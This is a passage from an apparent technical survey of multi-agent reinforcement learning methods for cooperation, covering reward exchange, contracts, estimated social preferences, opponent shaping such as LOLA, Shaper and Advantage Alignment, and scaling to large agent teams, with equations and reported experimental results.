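All three methods make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. The tokens add new reward when both cooperate, whereas DRIVE and the contract only move reward from one player to the other. If every original payoff became ten times as large, a token or fine of 2 would be too small, but DRIVE's payments would grow with the payoffs.

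Altmann and colleagues tested the methods with two to twelve agents, running each experiment 20 times. With stable rewards, agents trained with DRIVE and MATE cooperated about equally well in four-agent Coins and twelve-agent Commons Harvest. When the rewards rose, decayed or jumped during training, agents trained with DRIVE kept their level of cooperation, while those trained with MATE usually did not. LIO worked in four-agent Coins but not in the other games. Inequity aversion did poorly. This is weak evidence against it, because its weight on being ahead was only 0.05, below the 1/3 needed to remove greed in the table above.

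Because DRIVE uses the smallest difference, a defector's penalty depends on its worst-off neighbour and doesn't shrink as the group grows. But the method relies on honest reports. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could send false replies and impose undeserved penalties on others.

A binding contract makes payments between agents depend on what they do. In general, agent $i$ receives $U_i = r_i + t_i(a_1, \dots, a_N)$, where $r_i$ is its original reward and the transfers $t_i$ add up to zero across agents. Someone has to decide which behaviour counts as defecting and then enforce the payment. This is easy in a payoff table but harder in Clean Up, where an agent picking apples may have just finished cleaning.

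A designer may know what a good outcome looks like without knowing which actions to reward. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* starts by ranking recorded games by how well the group withstood and recovered from disruptions. The ranking uses the apples eaten by each agent, the apples left, inequality and the time between meals. The method then fits a reward function $R$ that gives the better game in each pair a higher total:

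$$\sum_{s \in \tau_{\text{better}}} R(s) > \sum_{s \in \tau_{\text{worse}}} R(s)$$

Here $\tau$ is the sequence of states in a game. When agents were trained on a mixture of this learned reward and their individual rewards, they depleted the apples less often and maintained their performance after disruptions. The designer needs access to whole games and has to choose what to measure, so the difficult judgement becomes how to rank games instead of how to set rewards.

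### Estimating what other agents earn

Agents built by different companies may have no reason to reveal their rewards. In October 2026, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested whether agents can learn to cooperate without this information. During training, each agent received the others' observations and actions but only its own rewards. It learned a model $f_i$ that predicted its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. It then applied the model to another agent's experience:

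$$\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j')$$

The result estimates what agent $i$ would have earned in agent $j$'s place. In the main experiments, all agents earned rewards for the same events, so it also estimated $j$'s actual reward.

Mohamed and colleagues combined the estimates with three social preferences: benevolence, value orientation and inequity aversion. Benevolence adds the others' average outcome, multiplied by a weight, to the agent's reward. Their version of value orientation adds a weighted sum of the agent's own and the others' outcomes.

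The estimates could be used to add the social preference to the reward, or to change the policy update while leaving the reward unchanged, so that an action gets more credit if the others then did better than expected. Some versions that changed the reward also had a look-ahead, which counts what the agent would expect to earn from the other's position. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned the river seems to be earning little, although apples will soon grow for it.

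The experiments used Clean Up, Commons Harvest and a simpler game called Escape Room. In Escape Room, an agent loses 1 point each time it pulls a lever. If at least half the agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and every agent waiting there gets 10 points. With five agents, the best total is 17 points, when three pull the lever and two leave. The researchers tuned each method on three training runs and reported averages from eight new runs.

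| Method | Escape Room, 5 agents | Clean Up, 5 agents | Poorest agent in Clean Up | Commons Harvest, 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual rewards** | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 |
| **Benevolence, true rewards** | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 |
| **Benevolence, estimates in the update** | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 |
| **Value orientation, true rewards** | 14.9 | 1,405 | 5 | 744 |
| **Value orientation, estimates in the update** | 4.7 | 1,205 | 84 | 213 |
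| **Inequity aversion, true rewards** | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 |
| **Inequity aversion, estimates in the reward, look-ahead** | 17.0 | 1,353 | 251 | 271 |

In Escape Room, agents with individual rewards never learned to pull the lever, but agents with estimates could learn to do so because they had learned the reward for reaching the open door from their own exits.

In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents did better with estimates than with true rewards. Only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead, which doubled their return, so the comparison isn't like for like. But with seven agents, those using estimates without the look-ahead still earned 1,069, while those with true rewards earned 345. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards exaggerate the inequality between an agent that has just eaten and one that is cleaning, but they did not test this explanation directly.

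The estimates were least useful in Commons Harvest. An agent lost 1 point for firing the beam and 50 for being hit by it, and these large penalties dominated what the reward model learned. They also explain the negative returns. Benevolent agents with estimates earned 416, about twice the 211 that selfish agents earned, but a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward earned 302. Nearly half of the improvement might therefore be unrelated to caring about others.

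Benevolence in the policy update still worked when agents could see only a 15 by 15 window of the map, with a return of about 1,280 in Clean Up. The return for inequity aversion with the look-ahead fell to zero. The reward estimates remained accurate, but the look-ahead got positions wrong in parts of the map the agent couldn't see.

### Which methods survive in larger groups

Mohamed and colleagues tested two to twelve agents in Escape Room, three to seven in Clean Up and up to nine in Commons Harvest, and retuned the methods for each group size.

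Benevolence in the policy update weakened as the group grew, because the update averages over the other $N-1$ agents and so gives less weight to the effect on each one. In Escape Room, this method reached the best possible total with two agents, 69% of it with ten and none of it with twelve. Inequity aversion with estimates in the reward reached the best total at every size tested from three to twelve, but with true rewards it earned only 3.8 of a possible 45 points with ten agents.

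At least one method with estimates solved Escape Room at every group size. Of the 16 versions tested, seven came within 10% of the best total with two agents, but only two or three did in each larger group.

The pattern in Clean Up was less clear.

| Method | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents | Poorest of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual rewards** | 373 | 248 | 313 | 5 |
| **Benevolence, true rewards** | 1,010 | 1,530 | 2,609 | 0 |
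| **Benevolence, estimates in the update** | 768 | 1,286 | 1,953 | 34 |
| **Inequity aversion, true rewards** | 820 | 964 | 345 | 11 |
| **Inequity aversion, estimates in the reward, look-ahead** | 664 | 1,353 | 1,006 | 100 |

Benevolence in the policy update kept improving as the group grew, so dilution had not yet hurt it much. Inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards earned less in groups of seven than in groups of five, but far more than those that used true rewards.

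With nine agents in Commons Harvest, every method with a social preference collapsed except value orientation with estimated rewards in the policy update. Inequity aversion fell to −12,818 with true rewards and −5,735 with estimates. Benevolence fell to −2,268 with true rewards and −3,770 with estimates, and value orientation fell to −1,720 with true rewards. Each beam hit lowers the group's score by 51 points, so the worst result implies at least 250 hits per episode. The one method that didn't collapse had earned no more than individual rewards with seven agents, so it may have avoided the collapse because it hardly changed what the agents did.

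Computation also limits the method. Every agent has to evaluate every other agent's experience, so the work grows with the square of the group size. A group of 100 would need about 69 times as many evaluations per step as a group of 12.

### Who does the work

A high group total can come with very unequal outcomes. In five-agent Clean Up, the benevolent agents with true rewards produced 1,530 apples, the most of any method in the main comparison, but their poorest agent got none. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards produced 12% less, but their poorest agent got 251 apples, close to the group's average of 271. Their two poorest agents did 51% of the cleaning, where an equal share would be 40%. In seven-agent Commons Harvest, one benevolent agent took about 560 of the group's 657 points.

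After reward exchange, one of Willis and colleagues' agents in Clean Up also cleaned all the time and picked no apples. If the agents really transfer their rewards, this agent receives some of the others' rewards for its work. But if the exchange is only a way of calculating rewards during training, the agent has learned to clean without getting anything in return. Papers should therefore report the lowest return of any agent and say whether it includes transfers.

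In Escape Room, someone has to lose a point each time, so agents must take turns for the division to be fair. Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated past returns and reduced the value of further gains for agents that had been ahead. In a group of five inequity-averse agents, the worst-off agent's average return rose from −1 to 1.27, while the group's total return fell from 17 to about 13. The agents now shared the lever but did not coordinate who pulled it next. Exactly three agents pulled it on the first step in 18% of episodes, as expected if each decided independently.

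The researchers also tested agents that valued apples differently, by making apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Clean Up. Agents using estimates then misjudged what the others earned. The poorest agent still did better with estimates than with true rewards under all three preferences, for example 224 against 117 with inequity aversion. Neither kind of agent gave more apples to those that valued them more, so the test doesn't show whether wrong estimates would mislead agents that tried to do this.

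### Does changing the rewards assume the problem away?

Rewarding agents for each other's success may seem to assume away the conflict of interest between them. This is mainly a problem when the agents have different owners, because each owner would prefer the others' agents to make the sacrifices. A company that owns all the agents can train them on any reward it likes.

Contracts answer part of the objection because agents can keep their own interests and choose whether to sign. In the prisoner's dilemma, two selfish players expect −2 each without a contract and −1 with one, so both would sign. In a larger group, an agent may prefer to stay out and benefit from the others' cooperation. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes that option, but then a single refusal blocks the contract. If each agent independently signs with probability 0.99, the contract takes effect 93%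 of the time with seven agents but only 37% with a hundred.

Voluntary reward exchange works in a similar way. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could commit in advance to sharing part of their profits with each other, which would give each nation a reason to protect the stock. The self-interest level shows how much they would have to share. But they would need to enforce the agreement, and a large group might have to share nearly all of its profits.

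An agent that can estimate others' outcomes doesn't need to see their rewards, but a selfish owner may still have no reason to give its agent a social preference. In Mohamed and colleagues' experiments, all the agents in a group learned by the same method. A useful next test would add one agent that learns only from its individual reward, and measure whether it earns more than the others and whether they continue to cooperate.

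## Training agents to influence how others learn

Reward sharing and social preferences give agents something other than their own reward to maximise. In opponent shaping, each agent still maximises its own reward, but it accounts for how its behaviour changes what the other agents learn. A selfish agent may then cooperate because this teaches its partner to cooperate. Researchers have found several ways to calculate this influence on learning, most of them meant to work in larger games than the previous method.

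### The extra term in LOLA

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) is the method with which Foerster and colleagues got selfish agents to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected returns. An ordinary learner, often called a naive learner, changes $\theta_1$ in the direction that raises $V_1$ while $\theta_2$ stays fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is a naive learner about to take a step of size $\eta$,

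$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta \, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2),$$

and tries to raise its return after that step, which for a small step is

$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1 + (\Delta\theta_2)^\top \nabla_{\theta_2} V_1.$$

Both factors in the last product depend on $\theta_1$, so the gradient has three terms:

$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 \;+\; \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2)\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1 \;+\; \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

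A naive learner uses only the first term. The middle term, which produces the shaping, combines how agent 1's policy changes the partner's next learning step with how much agent 1 gains from that change. The last term reflects how agent 1's policy changes the value of the step its partner would take anyway.

A simplified repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why this favours reciprocity. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability $q$ in every round, while agent 1 cooperates with probability $a$ after the partner cooperated and $b$ after it defected. Over a long game, agent 1 cooperates in a share $p = b + (a-b)q$ of the rounds. With the payoffs used earlier, the average returns per round are

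$$V_1 = 2q - 2 - p, \qquad V_2 = 2p - 2 - q.$$

The partner's learning step is $\eta\,(2(a-b) - 1)$, so it learns to cooperate only if $a - b$ exceeds ½. Naive learning never raises $a - b$ above ½, because it lowers both $a$ and $b$. LOLA's two extra terms add up to $\eta\,(5 - 4(a-b))$ for $a$ and $-\eta\,(5 - 4(a-b))$ for $b$. Since $a - b$ is at most 1, together they always push agent 1 to cooperate more after cooperation and less after defection.

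The push works best near mutual defection. If the partner almost never cooperates, agent 1 gives up almost no reward by promising to return cooperation, so even a small extra term raises $a$. In a one-shot game, agent 1 can't respond to what its partner did, and both extra terms are zero.

Reciprocity can be unfair, though. If agent 1 returns cooperation 60% of the time and never cooperates after a defection, a partner that always cooperates gets −1.8 per round and agent 1 gets −0.6. The partner would get −2 by always defecting, so cooperating is still better for it, but agent 1 takes most of the gain. Game theorists call such a strategy extortion.

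### Why LOLA was hard to scale

The extra terms contain second derivatives, one for each pairing of a parameter from one policy with a parameter from the other. Two policies with five parameters each give 25 such derivatives, while two networks with 100,000 parameters each give 10 billion. A program can avoid storing all these derivatives, but it still has to estimate their effect from a limited number of games. Looking several learning steps ahead makes the estimate harder.

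LOLA also requires the partner's parameters and learning rule, or estimates of them. The predicted step is wrong if the partner learns in a different way. This happens to both agents when two LOLA agents meet, because each treats the other as a naive learner. Later variants made learning more stable, made the two agents' assumptions consistent, or removed the dependence on how the policy is parameterised, but they still computed gradients through predicted learning steps.

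### The partner's learning as one long game

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids second derivatives by treating the partner's whole learning process as one long game. A trial consists of many episodes, and the partner updates its policy after each one. The shaping agent updates its own network only at the end of the trial, to maximise its total reward over all the episodes. This total includes any later gains from losing a few points early to teach the partner to cooperate. The agent therefore doesn't need to know how its partner learns, as long as it can practise against partners that learn in that way.

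M-FOS uses two networks, one that plays and one that adjusts the player between episodes. In 2023, *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* replaced them with a single network, Shaper, whose memory carries over between episodes and resets only when a new trial begins. Shaper can therefore respond to both its partner's latest action and how the partner has changed during the trial. The researchers trained it with an evolution strategy, which tries small random changes to the network and moves towards those that earn more reward over a trial.

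The paper tested Shaper on repeated matrix games about 100 times as long as those in earlier shaping research. It also used a two-player grid game called IPD in the Matrix, which works much like SocialJax's Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, with tokens for cooperating and for defecting. The table lists the shaping agent's return first and its naive partner's second. The Good Shepherd is an earlier shaping method without memory.

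| Shaping agent | Repeated prisoner's dilemma, per round | Coin Game, per episode | IPD in the Matrix, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shaper** | −0.1, −2.8 | 4.6, −3.4 | 22.4, 21.5 |
| **M-FOS** | −0.6, −2.3 | 3.1, 2.3 | 15.5, 23.9 |
| **Good Shepherd** | −1.0, −1.3 | 5.4, −4.2 | 16.2, 24.4 |
| **None (two naive learners)** | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.5, 0.3 | 5.6, 5.6 |

In IPD in the Matrix, Shaper and its partner each earned about four times as much as two naive learners did. Early in each trial, Shaper collected almost all the tokens, especially those for defecting. Its partner got mostly tokens for cooperating, earned points with them and learned to prefer them. M-FOS did much worse when trained with reinforcement learning instead of an evolution strategy, and its shaping agent earned 7.4 points, so the method of searching for a policy mattered as well as the network design.

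Shaper's memory of earlier episodes also helped in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the partner stopped learning after two episodes, Shaper switched to exploiting the partner's fixed policy and earned −0.8 per round. A version without that memory earned −1.25.

### What the Coin Game fails to test

The Coin Game has long been the standard next step in complexity after payoff-table games. It is a small version of Coins, and in some versions an agent loses 3 points instead of 2 when the other takes its coin. Cooperating takes several moves instead of one, so the game seems to test whether shaping works in that case.

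The Good Shepherd has no memory, so it shouldn't be able to punish a partner for an earlier defection, yet its agent earned more than Shaper's. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* attributes this to the positions on the grid, which often reveal what just happened. For example, the chance of both agents and a coin starting on the same square is only 0.12%. If all three are on the same square, both agents almost certainly went for the previous coin, so one of them was defecting.

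Shaping agents could also win without influencing what their partner learned. By the end of training, they were skilled enough to take every coin before a new partner could reach one. The partner then had nothing to learn from, and the agent's high score looked like successful shaping. To check for this, the researchers suggest pairing new learners with a skilled naive agent. If the learners can't improve against it either, a shaping agent's high score may come from skill alone. Showing each agent the grid from its own position made it easier for new partners to learn.

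### From action values to Advantage Alignment

Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness (LOQA), from 2024, predicts the partner's actions from their value to the partner instead of imagining its learning steps. As Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, describe it, LOQA assumes that the partner chooses action $b$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\hat\pi_2(b \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_2(s,b)}}{\sum_{b'} e^{Q_2(s,b')}},$$

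where $Q_2(s,b)$ is the return the partner can expect after that action. If cooperating and defecting are worth the same, the partner cooperates half the time. If agent 1 makes cooperating worth one point more by returning it later, the predicted probability rises to 73%. Because $Q_2$ depends on agent 1's policy, agent 1 can learn to raise the value of the partner's actions that benefit it. This takes only first derivatives, which the program can estimate from ordinary games. But the sum runs over all possible actions, so LOQA is hard to use where actions are continuous, such as naming a price.

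Advantage Alignment simplifies this further by leaving out the denominator. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average in that state. Most policy-gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to its advantage $A_1$. Advantage Alignment uses a modified advantage instead:

$$A^*_t = A_{1,t} + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_{1,k}\right)A_{2,t}$$

- $A_{1,t}$ is agent 1's own advantage at step $t$, as in ordinary learning.
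- The sum in brackets adds up agent 1's advantages so far, with older ones discounted by $\gamma$. It is positive if the interaction has gone well for agent 1.
- $A_{2,t}$ is the partner's advantage at step $t$, which is positive if the current actions help the partner.
- $\beta$ sets how much weight the shaping gets.

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of $A_{1,t} = -0.5$ for agent 1 and $A_{2,t} = 1$ for its partner, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. If agent 1's advantages were 0.5 one step ago and 1 two steps ago, their discounted sum is 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.26. The modified advantage is then −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.26 = 0.63, so cooperating becomes more likely. If the earlier advantages had been −0.5 and −1 instead, the modified advantage would be −1.63, and cooperating would become less likely. The agent learns to help its partner when its own earlier advantages were positive overall and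 to hurt it when they were negative. This gives a partner that cares about future rewards a reason to treat the agent well.

Duque and colleagues found that Advantage Alignment produced behaviour close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They also tested a game in which two agents bid for items that each values differently. Each agent gets a share of an item in proportion to its bid, so a selfish agent bids the maximum for everything. If one agent values two items at 5 and 1, and the other values them at 1 and 5, each gets 3 points when both bid the maximum for both items, and 4.33 when each bids low for the item it values less. Selfish agents learned to bid the maximum for everything. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards reached the better outcome with each other, but selfish agents exploited them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and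 still protected themselves against a partner that always bid the maximum.

The paper's proof that LOLA is a form of Advantage Alignment omits the middle term of LOLA's gradient, which runs through the partner's learning step, so it doesn't cover the part of LOLA that shapes the partner's learning. The paper also proves that Advantage Alignment leaves agents at a Nash equilibrium once they have reached one. This makes cooperation stable, but permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium too, and the extra term doesn't push agents to leave it.

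### Seven agents in Commons Harvest

With more than two agents, Advantage Alignment replaces $A_{2,t}$ with the sum of all the other agents' advantages. Duque and colleagues tested this version in Melting Pot's open Commons Harvest, which has seven agents. On Melting Pot's scale, a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained for the specific test scores 1. Advantage Alignment scored 1.63, while none of the other methods scored above 0.94.

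Five of the seven agents in the test were focal agents, meaning they used the policy under evaluation and counted towards the score. All five were copies of one network. The other two were greedy harvesters, so the test measures how well five identical agents cope with two exploiters.

The policy also came from the best of ten training runs. Duque and colleagues evaluated it 100 times, which gives a reliable score for that policy but not for the method. If scores follow a bell curve across runs, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A single training run with the same method should therefore score below 1.63 on average.

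The high score came partly from defending territory, as in the closed version of the game, and not only from sharing. With $\beta = 0.5$, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as possible. With $\beta = 2$, most produced agents that moved between patches and left some apples in each. These agents earned the most as a group but did badly in the test because greedy agents exploited them. The winning policy came from $\beta = 1$. Its agents guarded their own patches, fired at anyone who approached and harvested with moderate restraint.

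### Companies, investors and climate risk

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulated economy, with up to ten agents. The game covers 100 years and normally has five companies and three investors. Each year, companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. Extreme heat, heavy rain and drought can each destroy part of every company's capital. Spending by one company lowers the risk for all of them.

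The original game turned out not to be much of a dilemma. Even when investors cared almost only about sustainability, total wealth and spending on mitigation hardly changed. In the game's Schelling diagram, the supposedly cooperative policy of spending 0.5% of capital on mitigation gave a total wealth of about 3,500, while selfish learners reached about 4,000.

The reason lies in how the probability of each kind of disaster depends on $U_t$, the total that companies have spent on mitigation by year $t$:

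$$P_t = \frac{\mu t}{1 + \alpha\lambda U_t} + P_0$$

Here $P_0$ is the starting risk, $\mu$ sets how fast risk grows and $\alpha\lambda$ sets how effective the spending is. For a simplified version of the game, Duque and colleagues proved that if mitigation is very ineffective, it isn't worth the cost even for the whole group. If it is very effective, a selfish company will pay for it alone. The dilemma arises between these two extremes, where mitigation is worth the cost for the group but not for the company paying for it.

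They therefore raised $\alpha$ from 1 to 70, the value at which different incentives led to the clearest differences in behaviour. Each dollar then lowers risk as much as 70 dollars did before. The original game was calibrated to estimates of the cost of limiting warming to 1.5°C. This change breaks that calibration, so the modified game's results are of little use for judging how much real companies should spend.

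In the modified game, agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended with the highest total wealth. They reduced the climate risk to its minimum while spending less on mitigation than the other groups, because they spent mainly when the risk was rising. Capital was also spread more evenly across the companies.

The researchers then varied the group from one company and one investor to five of each, keeping the total starting capital fixed. Agents trained on the sum of all rewards failed to find the best outcome once there were more than two of each, probably because it became too hard to tell whose action had helped. Advantage Alignment reached about the same total wealth at every size except the smallest.

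All the companies shared one network and all the investors another, so the results don't show what would happen if separate owners trained their own agents. Sharing networks made Advantage Alignment more stable but made ordinary learners worse, and the comparison uses whichever setup worked better for each method.

Some of the success may also come from a temporary form of reward sharing. While agents are improving, their value estimates lag behind, so their actions keep turning out better than expected. The sum of past advantages is then positive on average. If that average is $b$, the modified advantage contains

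$$A_{i,t} + \beta\gamma b \sum_{j \neq i} A_{j,t},$$

which gives every other agent's advantage a positive weight whatever that agent has done. If $\beta\gamma b$ equals 1, this part is the same as training on a common reward. The effect fades as the value estimates catch up, and Duque and colleagues argue that it keeps agents from settling into defection early on. Agents trained in this way are therefore not purely selfish throughout training, even though the game pays each of them only its own reward.

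### How extortion can turn into cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) returned to the idea of one long game and corrected an error in how earlier methods assigned credit. A naive learner usually updates its policy after a batch of $B$ games played in parallel. An action in one game has only about $1/B$ of the influence on that update, but the updated policy plays in all $B$ games. If the shaping agent counts only the later rewards from the game in which it acted, it misses nearly all the benefit of teaching its partner.

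The method, called COALA-PG, therefore gives an action in game $g$ the credit

$$\frac{1}{B}\,G_g + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{h=1}^{B} F_h,$$

where $G_g$ is the reward still to come in the current episode of game $g$, and $F_h$ is the total reward from all later episodes of game $h$. With 100 parallel games, an action gets credit for later rewards in all 100 of them. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode. In the paper's experiments with neural networks, agents trained with M-FOS ended up defecting, while those trained with COALA-PG cooperated in a mixed group.

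The paper also explains why shaping leads to cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that learned to shape naive learners ended up extorting them, even if it started by always defecting. When two extortionists then trained against each other, each made cooperation more rewarding for the other, and both became more cooperative. Shaping agents also learned to cooperate with each other in a group that included naive learners, but in a group of only shaping agents, everyone defected. No agent in that group could watch another learn within a trial, so none discovered that its behaviour could change a partner.

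LOLA fits the same explanation. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's current policy. If it simulates only a few learning steps, the simulated learner still behaves much like the real partner, which is itself an extortionist, and the two agents cooperate. With many steps, the simulated learner moves so far from the partner's real policy that each agent trains only to extort. Two agents trained this way did badly against each other, although their policies still extorted new naive learners.

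The researchers also tested COALA-PG beyond payoff-table games, in a simplified two-player version of Clean Up. When COALA-PG agents trained in a mixed group played each other, they earned more, fired at each other less and divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with earlier methods. When their partner was a naive learner, they left most of the cleaning to it.

### Adapting to a partner within a single game

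In the work by Weis and colleagues described earlier, agents that trained with a mix of other learners and fixed strategies cooperated without a separate group of naive learners. The proposed explanation is that such an agent can act both as a naive learner and as an agent that exploits naive learners. Within a game, it adapts to its partner as a naive learner would between games, but without changing its network. The network changes more slowly, over many games, and can learn to exploit partners that adapt.

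Weis and colleagues tested this explanation one step at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to work out from the first rounds what kind of partner it had and to switch to the best response.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because its partner's best response to being extorted was to cooperate.
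3. They trained two of these extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within the game, and training then reinforced the cooperation.

The two experiments that ended in mutual defection support the same explanation. In the first, agents knew their partner's identity from the start, so they didn't need to adapt during the game and their partner couldn't influence them. In the second, agents trained only against another learner, so they never met the variety of fixed strategies that would have taught them to adapt. For one of the two training methods, the researchers also changed the data used for initial training in the second experiment, so the missing fixed strategies may not be the only cause. The other method had no such initial training and also ended in defection.

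In the third step, some pairs of agents trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, began to cooperate but later went back to defecting, depending on the random seed. Agents trained with a new method, which predicts how the game will continue and simulates 15 rounds ahead, cooperated more reliably.

These two-player experiments did not test whether this approach can scale. The argument that it can is that it needs only standard training methods and varied partners, and that current language models already adapt to what they read. In a larger group, an agent would have to work out several partners' strategies at once from their combined effect on its reward.

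### When every agent shapes, and when only one does

Good results against naive learners don't predict what will happen once several developers use shaping, because a method may do much worse against other shaping agents. In IPD in the Matrix, *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* paired agents that had trained only with naive learners. Two copies of Shaper earned about 16.5 each, less than the 22.4 that Shaper earned with a naive partner but about three times what two naive learners earned. When Shaper was paired with M-FOS, Shaper earned only 7.3 and M-FOS 5.1. Two copies of the Good Shepherd earned nothing.

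When only one agent shapes the other's learning, the other may gain or lose. Shaper's naive partner earned almost four times as much in IPD in the Matrix as it would have with another naive learner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, Shaper's partner got −2.8 per round, although always defecting would have guaranteed it at least −2. If a deployed agent keeps learning from its own reward, others may therefore train it to work for them. Researchers have begun to test shaping on language-model agents, which may face the same risk.

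### Cost, information and group size

Shaping methods differ greatly in how much compute they need. Duque and colleagues report that one training run on the Coin Game takes about 48 hours on an A100 GPU with Best Response Shaping, an earlier method, and 30 minutes on the same kind of GPU with Advantage Alignment. M-FOS and Shaper need many trials, each covering a partner's entire learning process, which would be impractical in a game where learning takes days.

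Advantage Alignment needs less computation partly because it uses more information. To calculate another agent's advantage, it needs that agent's rewards during training, as reward exchange does. Shaper, COALA-PG and the method of Weis and colleagues don't need other agents' rewards, so they are better suited to agents that belong to different owners. However, most of their tests have had only two players.

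The largest groups in these experiments had seven agents in Commons Harvest and ten in the investment game. Tests of Shaper with more players, described at the start of this reference, had mixed results.

Advantage Alignment's formula also suggests a problem for large groups. Suppose one of seven agents takes the last apple in a patch, which makes a second agent's past advantages negative. The extra term then makes the second agent more likely to choose actions that hurt the other six in total, because the term sums their advantages without regard to who took the apple. The five bystanders therefore count as much as the agent that took it, and a group of 100 would have 98 bystanders.

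## Training hundreds or thousands of agents at once

The opponent-shaping experiments had at most ten agents. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so researchers have to simplify the problem to train a hundred or a thousand together. Each simplification assumes something about how the agents resemble or affect each other, and training can fail when that assumption is wrong.

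### One policy for every agent

With parameter sharing, all agents use the same network. A hundred agents then need no more parameters than one, and each agent's experience improves the policy they all share. *SCoUT*, the method for communication within large teams, trains its agents this way.

Agents that share a network can still behave differently because they see different things. Sharing a network assumes that one rule suits every agent. This assumption fails when two agents see the same thing but should act differently, for example when both reach a door that only one can go through. Giving each agent an identifying number as an extra input can solve this, but the network then has more to learn.

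Sharing a network can also remove a social dilemma, depending on how the network learns. Suppose all $N$ agents in the public goods game give with the same probability $p$. If the algorithm calculates each agent's update with the others' behaviour held fixed, giving lowers the agent's payoff by $1 - r/N$, so $p$ falls. An evolution strategy instead changes the shared network, and so every agent's behaviour at once, and keeps the change if the average payoff rises. The average payoff is $1 + (r-1)p$, so $p$ rises. The agents learn to cooperate because none of them can learn to defect alone. Researchers who report cooperation in a large group with one network therefore need to say which update they used.

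### Central critics and value decomposition

MAPPO, a common baseline, adds a central critic to PPO that receives information from all agents during training. The critic's input usually grows with the number of agents, which makes the critic harder to train.

*SCoUT* simplifies the critic's output by assigning agents to overlapping groups. The critic estimates one value per group, and each agent's value is a weighted average of these estimates. An agent that belongs 80% to a group worth 5 points and 20% to a group worth 10 gets a value of 6. A team of 100 has ten groups, so the critic estimates ten values instead of 100. This works if agents in the same group are in similar situations.

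Value decomposition splits the team's value into one part for each agent. The simplest version, VDN, adds the parts:

$$Q_{\text{team}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(o_i, a_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes. Each agent can pick the action with the highest $Q_i$, and together these choices maximise the team's value. With 100 agents and five actions each, the team compares 500 values instead of $5^{100}$. QMIX, a more flexible version, replaces the sum with a learned function that never falls when any agent's $Q_i$ rises.

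Neither VDN nor QMIX can represent a game in which two agents score 1 point if they both choose left or both choose right, and 0 otherwise. In VDN, the values of left-left and right-right must have the same sum as the values of left-right and right-left, because both sums contain the same four parts, but the true sums are 2 and 0. QMIX fails because an agent's better action depends on what the other agent does. Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues note in *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that these restrictions rule out even some simple coordination tasks. Value decomposition also starts from a team reward, so it doesn't apply directly to agents with conflicting interests.

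### Groups, messages and neighbours

A team of 100 agents has 9,900 possible pairs of sender and recipient. *SCoUT* limits each agent to one message per step and encourages it to choose a recipient in its own group. The groups change only every ten steps, so agents don't have to choose recipients from scratch at each step.

A second critic evaluates each message by estimating the recipient's value with and without it. If the value is 7 with messages from A and B but 5 without A's message, A gets a credit of 2 for sending it. This calculation can't separate the effects of messages that are useful only in combination. The team needs the critics and groups only during training. Afterwards, each agent acts on what it sees and the messages it receives.

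Some methods use a hierarchy instead, with a manager that gives instructions to groups of agents. In *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks*, Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 120 papers and concluded that such hierarchies are central to scaling to larger teams. But one method in the review, FCRL, ran into difficulties with more than six controllers.

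Another way to simplify training is to assume that each agent depends only on its neighbours. A traffic light can then learn from the junctions near it and ignore the rest of the city. This is reasonable if effects fade quickly with distance. On a street grid, each junction has $4k$ others $k$ blocks away. If a junction's influence halves with every block, those more than five blocks away account for 11% of the total influence. In Clean Up, the assumption fails because the river affects apple growth throughout the orchard, so an agent can depend on a cleaner it never sees.

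### The mean-field update

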